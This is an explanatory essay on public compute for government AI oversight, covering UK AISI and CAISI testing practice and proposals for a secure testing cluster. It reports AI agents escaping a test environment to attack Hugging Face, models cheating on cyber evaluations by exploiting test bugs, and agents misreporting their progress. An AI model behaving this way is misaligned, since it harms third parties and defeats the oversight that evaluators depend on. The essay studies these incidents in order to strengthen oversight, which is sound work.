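# Public compute for AI oversight: whether governments need their own GPU clusters to check private AI labs

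## What computing power is and how governments test AI models

Public compute for AI oversight is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and uses to check what private AI companies say about their models. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier labs, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they sell it, such as whether it can break into a company's network or help someone make a chemical weapon. When a lab announces that a new model is safe enough to release, a government can accept the lab's claim or run its own tests. To run tests, it needs skilled people, access to the model and computers to run it on. The dispute is over how many computers a government needs and whether it has to own them.

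The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that oversight often relies on what companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Governments have since gained a good deal of access, but the British and American testing arrangements are voluntary.

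### Chips, hours and operations

"Compute" is short for computing power. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Most AI work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first developed to render images. In one second, a data-centre GPU of the 2023 generation can do about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP, which would take a person more than 30 million years at one operation per second.

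Labs link GPUs into clusters so that thousands of them can work on one problem. Heim and colleagues described data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and the biggest have grown since. Work on these machines is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a thousand GPUs working for one hour and one GPU working for six weeks both come to about a thousand GPU-hours.

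Training takes more compute than any other part of making a model. The cluster feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and keeps adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs are good. In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A GPU from that year running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run at the threshold takes around 70 million GPU-hours, or 20,000 GPUs for nearly five months.

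Training a model produces a file of its weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, so labs guard it closely.

Running a finished model is called inference. One copy of a trillion-weight model needs a server or two, but serving millions of customers takes many copies. Evaluators usually measure inference in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb, based on software and hacking tasks, that a model uses thousands of tokens on a job that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's job, and billions on a week's work.

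### The British and American institutes

Two government bodies do much of the testing. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to top models.

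Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department announced its new form in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

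CAISI has since changed its name again. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST's official page for the office is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. October press reports that use "CAISSI", such as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, therefore have the current name right. The office did almost all of its published testing as CAISI, which remains the more convenient name.

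### How a government evaluation runs

Evaluators can test most leading models only if the developer grants access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from May 2026, describes the American terms. Developers let CAISI test models before public release and often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These safeguards are the filters and trained refusals that keep a public model from helping with dangerous requests. Evaluators use these versions to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

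Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough GPUs run the models without permission, but governments may want to test a model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the deadline that the model's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had set for releasing the weights. The evaluators could run only some of their cyber tests because of the model's "hosting setup", the assessment's term for how the model was available at the time. Their overall score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the scores for other models. More government GPUs would probably not have fixed this on their own, because a government can't run a model on its own cluster without the weights.

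Access also varies in depth. A black-box tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A white-box tester can also inspect the numbers passing through the model as it works, or modify the model, for instance by training it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is still black-box testing if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Black-box tests can run on the lab's own servers, with the government paying for tokens or getting them free. White-box work generally requires either the weights on a machine that the tester controls or a special interface that the lab builds and runs.

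Once evaluators have access, they choose tasks. UK AISI's founding paper listed four areas: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Tests also take different forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring. Red-teaming is an attempt to break the safeguards. In an agentic evaluation, the model uses software tools over many steps to work towards a goal. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, left red-teaming and agentic tests out of its best-practice guidance because agentic tests in particular raise separate problems, such as how to build the sealed environment in which the model operates.

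The Kimi K3 assessment used a benchmark and an agentic test. The benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. The agentic test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated company network for the model to break into. It has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack path.

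Good tasks take a lot of work to build, and little of that work depends on GPUs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December 2026 that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity range. OpenAI's model then completed it at a median cost of $168 a run.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators write better prompts, supply tools and let the model work longer by raising its token budget. AISI gave one recent model 2.5 million tokens per hacking task and estimated that it could reliably do jobs that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about four hours. No model in its tests completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. A failure may therefore mean only that the evaluator set the token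 budget too low. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

A model can also fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so evaluators repeat their runs. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, making ten attempts instead of one raises that chance from 10% to 65%, so evaluators would still miss the ability about a third of the time. Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests completed it in six and seven. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so testing one model on one task ten times can use a billion.

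Then people read the transcripts, the full logs of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives two reasons for looking beyond the pass rate. Two models with the same score may behave quite differently, with one more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. The test itself may also have bugs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router in Zero Energy that let the model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The bug is not apparent from GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 12 successes in 12 attempts. Models also cheat by reaching the answer in a way the test's designers did not intend, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability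 evaluations. Because a single run can last 15 hours or more, the institute has written software to help its staff follow what an agent did.

The last step is the report, and much of its value comes from stating the conditions of the test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the models ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the versions that the public uses. Help Net Security lists further limits: no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and the evaluators did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. However, more money or better tools might have produced an even stronger result.

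Official standards for this testing are new. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person, reached the draft stage in November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

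This process cannot give a government a verdict of "safe". The UK government said at the start that its institute does not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. A successful break-in proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it doesn't. How much weaker depends on how hard the evaluators tried, which depends partly on how much compute they had.

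### Three policies that share a word

Arguments about "compute policy" often run together three different things.

One approach is to regulate AI by controlling who gets the chips. This framework comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, chips can be counted, and very few companies make them. Governments could use these properties to see who is building what (through reporting rules or a chip registry), to steer resources towards beneficial uses, and to enforce limits. They could do all this without owning GPUs, but it would leave labs' safety claims largely untested. Heim and colleagues studied what cloud companies could tell a regulator about their customers, and found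 that the companies can probably distinguish training from inference and measure how much compute a customer used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the companies cannot confirm that a particular evaluation took place or that the lab reported its result accurately.

Governments also fund compute for science and industry. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, is meant to give researchers access to machines they could not otherwise afford. Evaluators may also get time on these machines, but a government can spend heavily on research computing and still have almost no compute available for testing a frontier model at short notice.

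The dispute is about oversight compute, the computing capacity a government holds to check AI labs. This is a separate proposal from chip controls and research computing, so a person can favour strict controls and generous research computing and still think a regulator doesn't need its own cluster.

### What "comparable" capacity means

Advocates sometimes say that governments need computing capacity comparable to that of the labs. "Comparable" can mean as much as a lab owns, which is at least tens of thousands of GPUs and enough to train a frontier model from scratch. It can also mean enough to repeat the tests that matter, which may be very little. For example, twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000.

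That figure is at the low end of the range. It covers one test of one model and doesn't include examining the model's internals. The cost rises if the government has to host the model itself, and rises further if officials want to re-run part of the training to check that the lab described it truthfully. So how modest the second reading is depends on which tests the government wants to run. Much of the dispute over public compute depends on which reading people have in mind. Someone who finds a state-owned rival to the labs' clusters absurd may have no objection to a small government cluster for testing.

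## The case for a large public cluster

The case for giving governments a lot of computing power of their own has five premises:

1. Labs know far more about their models than governments do.
2. Outsiders who cannot repeat a lab's test cannot check its result.
3. Repeating tests takes compute.
4. A checker who relies on the lab for machines or money is a weaker checker.
5. Clusters and skilled teams take years to build, so a government that waits until it needs them will be too late.

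If all five premises hold, governments should start building now. The argument comes from several texts with different purposes, and none of them contains all of it. Most of the premises support only some independent capacity, which could be small. To justify a cluster on the labs' scale, an advocate has to add another premise, such as that public bodies should build frontier models themselves, or that AI agents will do so much of the oversight work that a regulator's compute will determine how much it can get done.

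### Repeating what the labs report

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by nearly 60 people from OpenAI, universities, think tanks and other organisations. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence can support or undermine. University researchers had no financial stake in whether industry's claims held up, but they lacked the computing power to check them. The last of the report's ten recommendations was that governments should pay for much more computing power for academics so they could do this work.

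Brundage and colleagues thought academics could use public compute to train open alternatives to commercial models. Academics could also run their own copies of commercial models, which might expose problems that remote testing misses, and use AI systems to search other AI systems for faults. They could repeat a developer's training to check whether it took as much compute as the developer reported.

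These uses need very different amounts of compute. Repeating a whole training run takes about as much as the developer used, which can be tens of millions of GPU-hours, while running one copy of a finished model takes only a server or two. The report concedes that black-box testing needs no significant compute, because the tester can reach the model remotely. It doesn't say how much compute academics should get. It suggests that cloud credits might do as well as government-built machines, and it advises funders to weigh the cost against other uses of public money.

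Repeating tests takes compute, but a government needs lab-scale machines for this kind of checking only if it wants to repeat entire training runs.

Outsiders can check some of what they can't repeat. The other nine recommendations in the 2020 report included third-party audits and audit trails, which are records of how developers built and deployed a system. An auditor can learn a lot from such records without re-running anything, but one who repeats the work doesn't have to trust that the records are complete.

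Repeating a lab's tests also requires access, which hardware doesn't provide. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since called for outside experts to investigate the worst incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants those experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A government with 100,000 idle GPUs could do neither unless the lab agreed or the law required it to cooperate.

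### Measuring AI from inside government

The 2020 report would have given the compute to academics. By 2021, Jack Clark, who co-wrote that report, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival lab. That year, he and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should continuously measure AI systems' abilities and effects. They wanted governments to do the core of this work in-house because that would be more useful to policymakers, leave the state less dependent on third parties, and give the public sector people who understood the technology.

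They predicted that if governments declined, the information gap between governments and companies would widen, new products would catch policymakers by surprise, and lawmakers would respond with hurried, ill-informed rules. They also predicted that companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. These predictions were never properly tested, because Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes from 2023 onwards.

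Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects and did not request a large cluster in their proposal. They wanted to keep core infrastructure such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes inside government. They modeled the proposal partly on a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups.

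In a footnote they also ruled out privileged access. Governments would test what an ordinary customer could buy and would not ask for a company's internal information. This would exclude much of what CAISI now does, such as testing unreleased models. The 2021 remedy for labs knowing more than governments was therefore fairly modest, mostly skilled officials and good measurement tools. Today's remedy goes further, but mainly in how much the labs let officials see.

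In 2023, the British government set up the taskforce that became UK AISI. Soon after, Clark (2023), in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, guessed that about 90% of its analysis would need only an API, the connection through which customers send requests to a model on the company's servers. The taskforce would need its own machines mainly for models that had no API, such as one whose weights had leaked. He suggested three engineers to build the software for running models, two to look after a cluster, and five to ten people to design tests. He wanted the cluster on a commercial cloud because he expected government supercomputers to be slow and awkward to work with. He also thought the taskforce did not need to be able to train models.

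He did think technical weakness was dangerous. He expected a taskforce that couldn't do technical work itself to end up believing whatever industry's experts told it, so his solution was to hire engineers.

### Building models as well as testing them

Seven months later, Clark asked the US Congress for much more. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), he urged the government to fund infrastructure for developing AI "on par with (or near to) industry capabilities". He was speaking for Anthropic in support of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to compute, data and models. Anthropic was a partner in its pilot.

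Clark's testimony indicates what being "on par" would cost. He said that training a frontier model cost $1–5 million in 2020 and $50–100 million in 2022 and 2023, and could cost $1 billion towards the end of 2025. He also cited Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost about $10.5 billion at retail prices.

Clark's two requests are compatible because they have different purposes. The British taskforce was supposed to test other people's models. In his testimony, he wanted American academics to be able to work at the same scale as industry, so that they could develop applications that companies neglect and young scientists could learn to handle very large models without joining a company. He also listed studying the safety of existing models and creating a "legitimate third-party" to assess them, but neither would require the ability to train a frontier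 model.

Dean Ball made a similar case from a different political direction. He opposed California's proposed AI safety law and thought government should build things instead of telling developers what to do. In Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, he wrote that public research should "at least keep pace" with the labs, because they had stopped publishing much of what they learned. He supported the full version of NAIRR, whose planners put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

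That is about a quarter of the retail price of the chips Meta wanted by the end of a single year. The pilot was much smaller: *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates that it supplied the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s to the entire American research community, or one for every 70 in Meta's plan. The labs keep buying chips, so a government that wanted to keep pace would have to spend on this scale every year. Supporters of public compute have often described ambitions many times larger than the programme they were endorsing.

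A wider movement for "public AI" also wants governments to build their own AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) defines the term as government efforts to develop any layer of AI, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Supporters hope that public projects will serve needs the market ignores, compete with the few dominant companies and make countries less reliant on foreign firms. Harvard's Ash Center likewise calls for federal capacity to "create, evaluate, and deploy public AI".

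These arguments are mostly about who should benefit from AI, and Sitaraman and Parek leave regulation out of their definition altogether. But one of their points matters for oversight. They argue that a government that buys all its AI from contractors may lose the deep understanding of the technology that it needs to act independently of its contractors, or even to write good contracts. The same argument could apply to testing, since officials who had trained a frontier model would know from experience where a lab might cut corners and which of its technical claims were implausible.

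This is probably the best oversight argument for a cluster big enough to train frontier models, but building one is an expensive way to acquire the knowledge. A government can hire people who have already trained such models at a lab, and Clark told Congress that the private sector was the clearest place to learn how. Salaries are a serious obstacle, but even very high ones for a few dozen people would cost far less than $10 billion. A government that built the cluster would have to hire many of the same people anyway.

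### Relying on the company under examination

The claim that relying on companies for compute weakens oversight of them has better support. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that donated compute rises and falls with the donor's commercial fortunes, so researchers can't rely on it in the long run. Clark testified that Anthropic gave some outside researchers free or cheap access to its models, but every query cost the company money and teaching the researchers to use the models took staff time. Anthropic also had to choose whom to help, and it favoured safety research because that was what it knew. Clark admitted that the company couldn't tell whether this was the best use of its models.

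The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a more recent example. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for a total of six days. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits and used roughly $400,000 of them. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from what they published.

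They also knew that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. But they found OpenAI very forthcoming. It invited them back twice and gave them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

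The investigators' dependence on OpenAI is a real weakness, but compute was the easiest part of it to remove. A public cluster could have replaced some of the credits, though a government testing body could find $400,000 without building one. Whoever owned the GPUs, the investigators would still have needed OpenAI's records, its permission to publish them, and its cooperation for any experiment on an unreleased model.

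Governments outside the United States also depend on continued access to American models. In June 2026, President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and British users lost access for three weeks. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* uses the episode to argue that Britain needs leverage over its AI supply. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, however, including Americans, and a British cluster could have kept them running only if it already held their weights. Hosting the models for testing would take a few well-protected servers, so the episode supports domestic hosting much more than a large cluster.

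### Spending before the need is clear

The last of the five premises is about time. The UK's AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, warned in a policy paper on foundation models that a country without national capability would face a technology gap that got harder to close each year. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest argument for early spending. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be like or which rules they will require, and recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing sound legal powers all take years. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently later.

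The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "almost unlimited" money on preparation, as long as the measures don't slow innovation or do harm. They argue from expected value that a measure with probability p of producing a benefit B is worth a cost C whenever p × B is greater than C. If p is 5%, the benefit has to be more than 20 times the cost. Almost any realistic measure meets that test when the benefit is a better outcome from the most important invention in history.

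Winter and Bullock don't ask for government GPUs. They discuss compute as a possible way to decide which models a law should cover. Their proposals include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, and better security at the labs. They want Congress to write CAISI into law and fund it properly, and they call recruiting and keeping talented people the most important factor in building capacity. Bullock (2026) again put hiring "first and foremost" in a shorter version that July.

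PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *Anthropic co-founder proposes 'Radical Optionality' for government AI capacity*, wrongly credits the idea to Clark and wrongly presents it as a plan for states to build or acquire their own compute. Clark summarised the essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, where he agreed with all its recommendations and stressed talent and more funding for UK AISI and CAISI. He didn't call for state compute either.

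An advocate of a large cluster could still borrow the reasoning, up to a point. The expected-value argument would justify a cluster, but it would also justify nearly everything else, so it can't help a government choose between GPUs and engineers. The argument from long lead times favours engineers, because hiring a good team and preparing a secure site are slow, and neither loses its value quickly. GPUs age fast as better chips come out, and a government can usually rent them sooner than it can recruit the people to use them. This suggests getting the people and the secure site first and buying most of the hardware when there is work for it. The main risk is that the labs will have already reserved most of the available chips. Even a well-funded government might then have to wait, so it would make sense to sign contracts that guarantee capacity in an emergency.

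Winter and Bullock also take seriously the danger that governments will use control over AI to entrench themselves, and they prefer measures that help a state protect its citizens without equally increasing its power to threaten them. A state-owned cluster that could train a frontier model is harder to defend by that standard than a skilled testing team, which meets it fairly easily.

### When AI agents do the checking

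A newer argument treats compute as a form of labour. If AI agents take over most of the work of designing tests, reading transcripts and investigating incidents, the amount of oversight a regulator can do would depend on how many agents it has the compute to run.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that testing complex AI systems might require other AI systems and could become increasingly compute-intensive. The Hugging Face inquiry is an example. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people couldn't read them all in the time available, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They also needed OpenAI to raise its rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can send requests, because credits alone would not have let them get through the material quickly.

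Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has come closest to stating the argument outright. He fears a "tokenocracy" in which "only the folks who have tokens, who have access to GPUs" can do the research that holds labs accountable. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports the remark from a September panel, where Frazier pointed out that the investigators had worked unpaid and on OpenAI's credits.

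Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes that Congress give every American a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any certified provider. He mainly worries that poorer people will fall behind in court, at work and at school, which is a different problem from overseeing AI labs, and his proposal doesn't involve a state cluster. A regulator could likewise get a token budget and buy from whichever company it liked.

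*Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives another reason to expect this demand. It argues that AI will lower the cost of some compliance work, and that this will go best if regulators also responsibly automate their own oversight. A regulator that still did everything by hand could fall far behind companies that used AI to produce their evidence.

A thousand week-long jobs, or roughly 20 years of skilled work, would use a trillion tokens if each job took a billion, in line with AISI's rule of thumb. At $1 per million tokens, a round figure used only for illustration, they would cost $1 million. At that volume, a regulator can buy tokens instead of running its own cluster.

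The compute needed to review what labs' AI agents write has no obvious ceiling. Repeating a particular test takes a fixed amount of compute, but the amount of text to review grows as labs use agents more. A regulator might want its own models to review 1% of what a lab's agents write. If the lab ran those agents on 350,000 GPUs, and reviewing text took as much compute as producing it, the regulator would need 3,500 GPUs. It would probably need fewer, because models process text faster than they generate it, but the number would rise whenever the lab expanded its fleet. Of the arguments for a large public cluster, this is the only one that explains why a regulator itself, rather than a public AI developer, would want thousands of GPUs and keep adding more.

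A regulator that buys AI agents for its oversight work from the labs would also depend more on the companies it oversees. Those companies could raise the price, slow the service or withdraw the model. The regulator could use one lab's model to examine another's, or run open-weight models on hardware it controls. The second option would make it more independent, though the models might be weaker.

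For now, the quality of the agents limits the argument. Wijk and colleagues called theirs "often-unreliable", and more GPUs would have given them more doubtful findings to check. Until agents become more reliable, a regulator that wants to run more of them will also have to hire more people who can tell when the agents are wrong.

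## The case for a small, highly secured testing cluster

Brundage and colleagues doubted in 2020 that people checking a lab's claims would always need as much compute as the lab, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. More recent proposals would give governments hundreds of GPUs instead of hundreds of thousands, and put most of the effort into securing those GPUs against thieves.

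### The CAISI+ proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an American version of the idea. It recommends expanding CAISI into a body called CAISI+, which would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, warn the president and the National Security Council in an emergency, and research how to make AI reliable and secure.

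The core of CAISI+'s compute would be an "air-gapped" facility, with no connection to outside networks, for the most sensitive work. CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on machines at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have some of the government's largest supercomputers. The memo also suggests looking into a federal pilot programme for reserve computing as a source of extra capacity in a crisis.

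The memo divides work between the two pools by how sensitive the test is, but a frontier lab's unreleased weights are sensitive whatever the test. Copying them to a national laboratory for a routine benchmark would undo much of the protection that the core was built to provide. The second pool is better suited to work that involves no secret weights, such as building and debugging tests, analysing transcripts, or running models whose weights are already public.

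CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up, compared with the memo's estimate of $400–600 million to build a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility. With 80 to 150 technical staff, it would cost $67–155 million a year to run, roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's mid-2025 budget of $10 million. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called for a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, a minimum that falls within the memo's range for annual running costs.

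Under an ambitious timetable, CAISI was to get temporary access to classified computers at the national laboratories within six months, start building the core after 12 to 18 months, and reach full capacity by early 2027. In the second half of 2026, the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the government build a prototype of such a facility.

### Where the estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs comes from

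The memo takes its estimate of how many GPUs the core needs from "other researchers" and does no calculation of its own. They hypothesised that a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster" would need only 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs. The source is probably Lennart Heim's *A Trusted AI Compute Cluster for AI Verification and Evaluation* (2024), whose title almost matches the name in the memo.

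The memo supports the figure of 512 GPUs only by comparing it with training clusters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100 GPUs, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. A cluster of 512 GPUs would be about 3% the size of the first and a quarter of 1% the size of the second. The memo doesn't show that a cluster this small would be big enough for testing.

A rough calculation suggests that 128 to 512 GPUs would be enough, at least for running models. These GPUs usually come eight to a server, so 128 fill 16 servers and 512 fill 64. If one copy of a frontier model needs one or two servers, the cluster could run between 8 and 64 copies at once, enough for ten or nearly ten simultaneous attempts at a hacking task. The number of GPUs needed depends on the size of the models, which labs often keep secret, so the range is a rough estimate of hundreds of GPUs, not a specification.

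### Why protection costs more than the chips

Buying 512 H100s would cost about $15 million at about $30,000 each, the retail price implied by the figures in Clark's testimony. Newer chips, servers and networking would raise the cost, but even if they tripled it, the hardware would take up less than a third of the memo's lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+. The rest has to cover the secure building and the organisation around it.

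The cluster needs strong security because some tests combine a lab's model weights with secret test material. The memo argues that certain evaluations need full access to the weights, so the government has to host the model. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires questions whose correct answers are classified. Even the questions can reveal sensitive information, because they indicate which details matter. Sending them to a lab's servers would expose government secrets, but hosting the model on a government machine exposes the lab's weights. A facility that holds both is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

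Most discussions of how well to protect weights use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the nonprofit research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. Each security level (SL) is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
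|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
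| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The top two levels differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. SL4 guards against states that can each run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 guards against the few operations that the most capable governments give top priority, with teams that may spend years on one target.

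At SL5, someone supervises every visitor and employee, and guards regularly inspect devices. Engineers disable most communication at the hardware level. They also make the model take the same time to produce every answer, because differences in timing can leak information. Software and hardware come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier. Staff cannot recover a lost encryption key, because a recovery system would give thieves another way in. Strict rules on moving data prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts out of the room.

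The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed on the first two levels but much less on the last two. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale summarises expert judgement, and nobody has tested it by building systems to each level and counting break-ins.

A testing cluster should be easier to protect than a commercial AI service. A lab has to keep its model available to customers over the internet, and RAND identified this as the part of SL5 that needed more research. Evaluators have no customers, and the data they need to take out is tiny compared with the weights. If the hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the building, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to get out. The transcript of a 100-million-token test, at about four bytes a token, would take seven minutes.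 Some of RAND's experts thought such limits did little good and badly hampered legitimate use, but the second objection is much weaker for a testing cluster.

Isolation would still slow testing down. Evaluators would have to bring their tools and simulated networks inside and fix bugs there. RAND's example of putting security first is a rule against plugging an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. White-box researchers would find this burdensome because they constantly rewrite their code.

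### A new place to steal the weights from

The main objection to the cluster is that it creates another copy of the weights. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways that thieves can get around an otherwise comprehensive security system. If thieves have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the lab and an independent 20% chance of stealing them from the government, the second copy raises the risk of at least one theft from 20% to 36%. If the chance of theft from the government is only 1%, the risk rises to just under 21%.

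So the objection depends mostly on how well the government would protect its copy, and government control is little guarantee of security. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches. The CAISI+ memo itself cites reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling". A government cluster would probably also hold several labs' models, so one successful break-in could expose more than a break-in at any single lab.

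Guards and air gaps also do little to stop evaluators from sharing what they remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques that labs use to improve their models. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because people can pass them on in conversation, and access to the weights can reveal some of them. A lab might therefore object to white-box testing even in a perfectly secure building.

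Supporters can point out that the labs' own copies of the weights are not especially safe. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on SL4, though she stressed that this was her own estimate. Harris and Harris (2025) went much further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, calling every American frontier lab "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese state. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2026 that well-resourced state hackers could steal weights from the companies and that no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5. If theft is already likely, a well-protected second copy adds little to the risk, but a poorly protected one still adds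 a lot.

Another reply is to build in stages. The CAISI+ memo proposes starting with the Energy Department's existing classified computers while work on the core begins. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's case for the core, which relies on a finding by Gladstone AI, the Harrises' consulting firm, that existing data centres are not secure enough to stop a determined state. The interim machines could still run classified tests on models whose weights are public, but holding a lab's unreleased weights there would carry the risk that the core is meant to remove. The memo itself concludes that CAISI+ could not host frontier models at all without a secure enough cluster.

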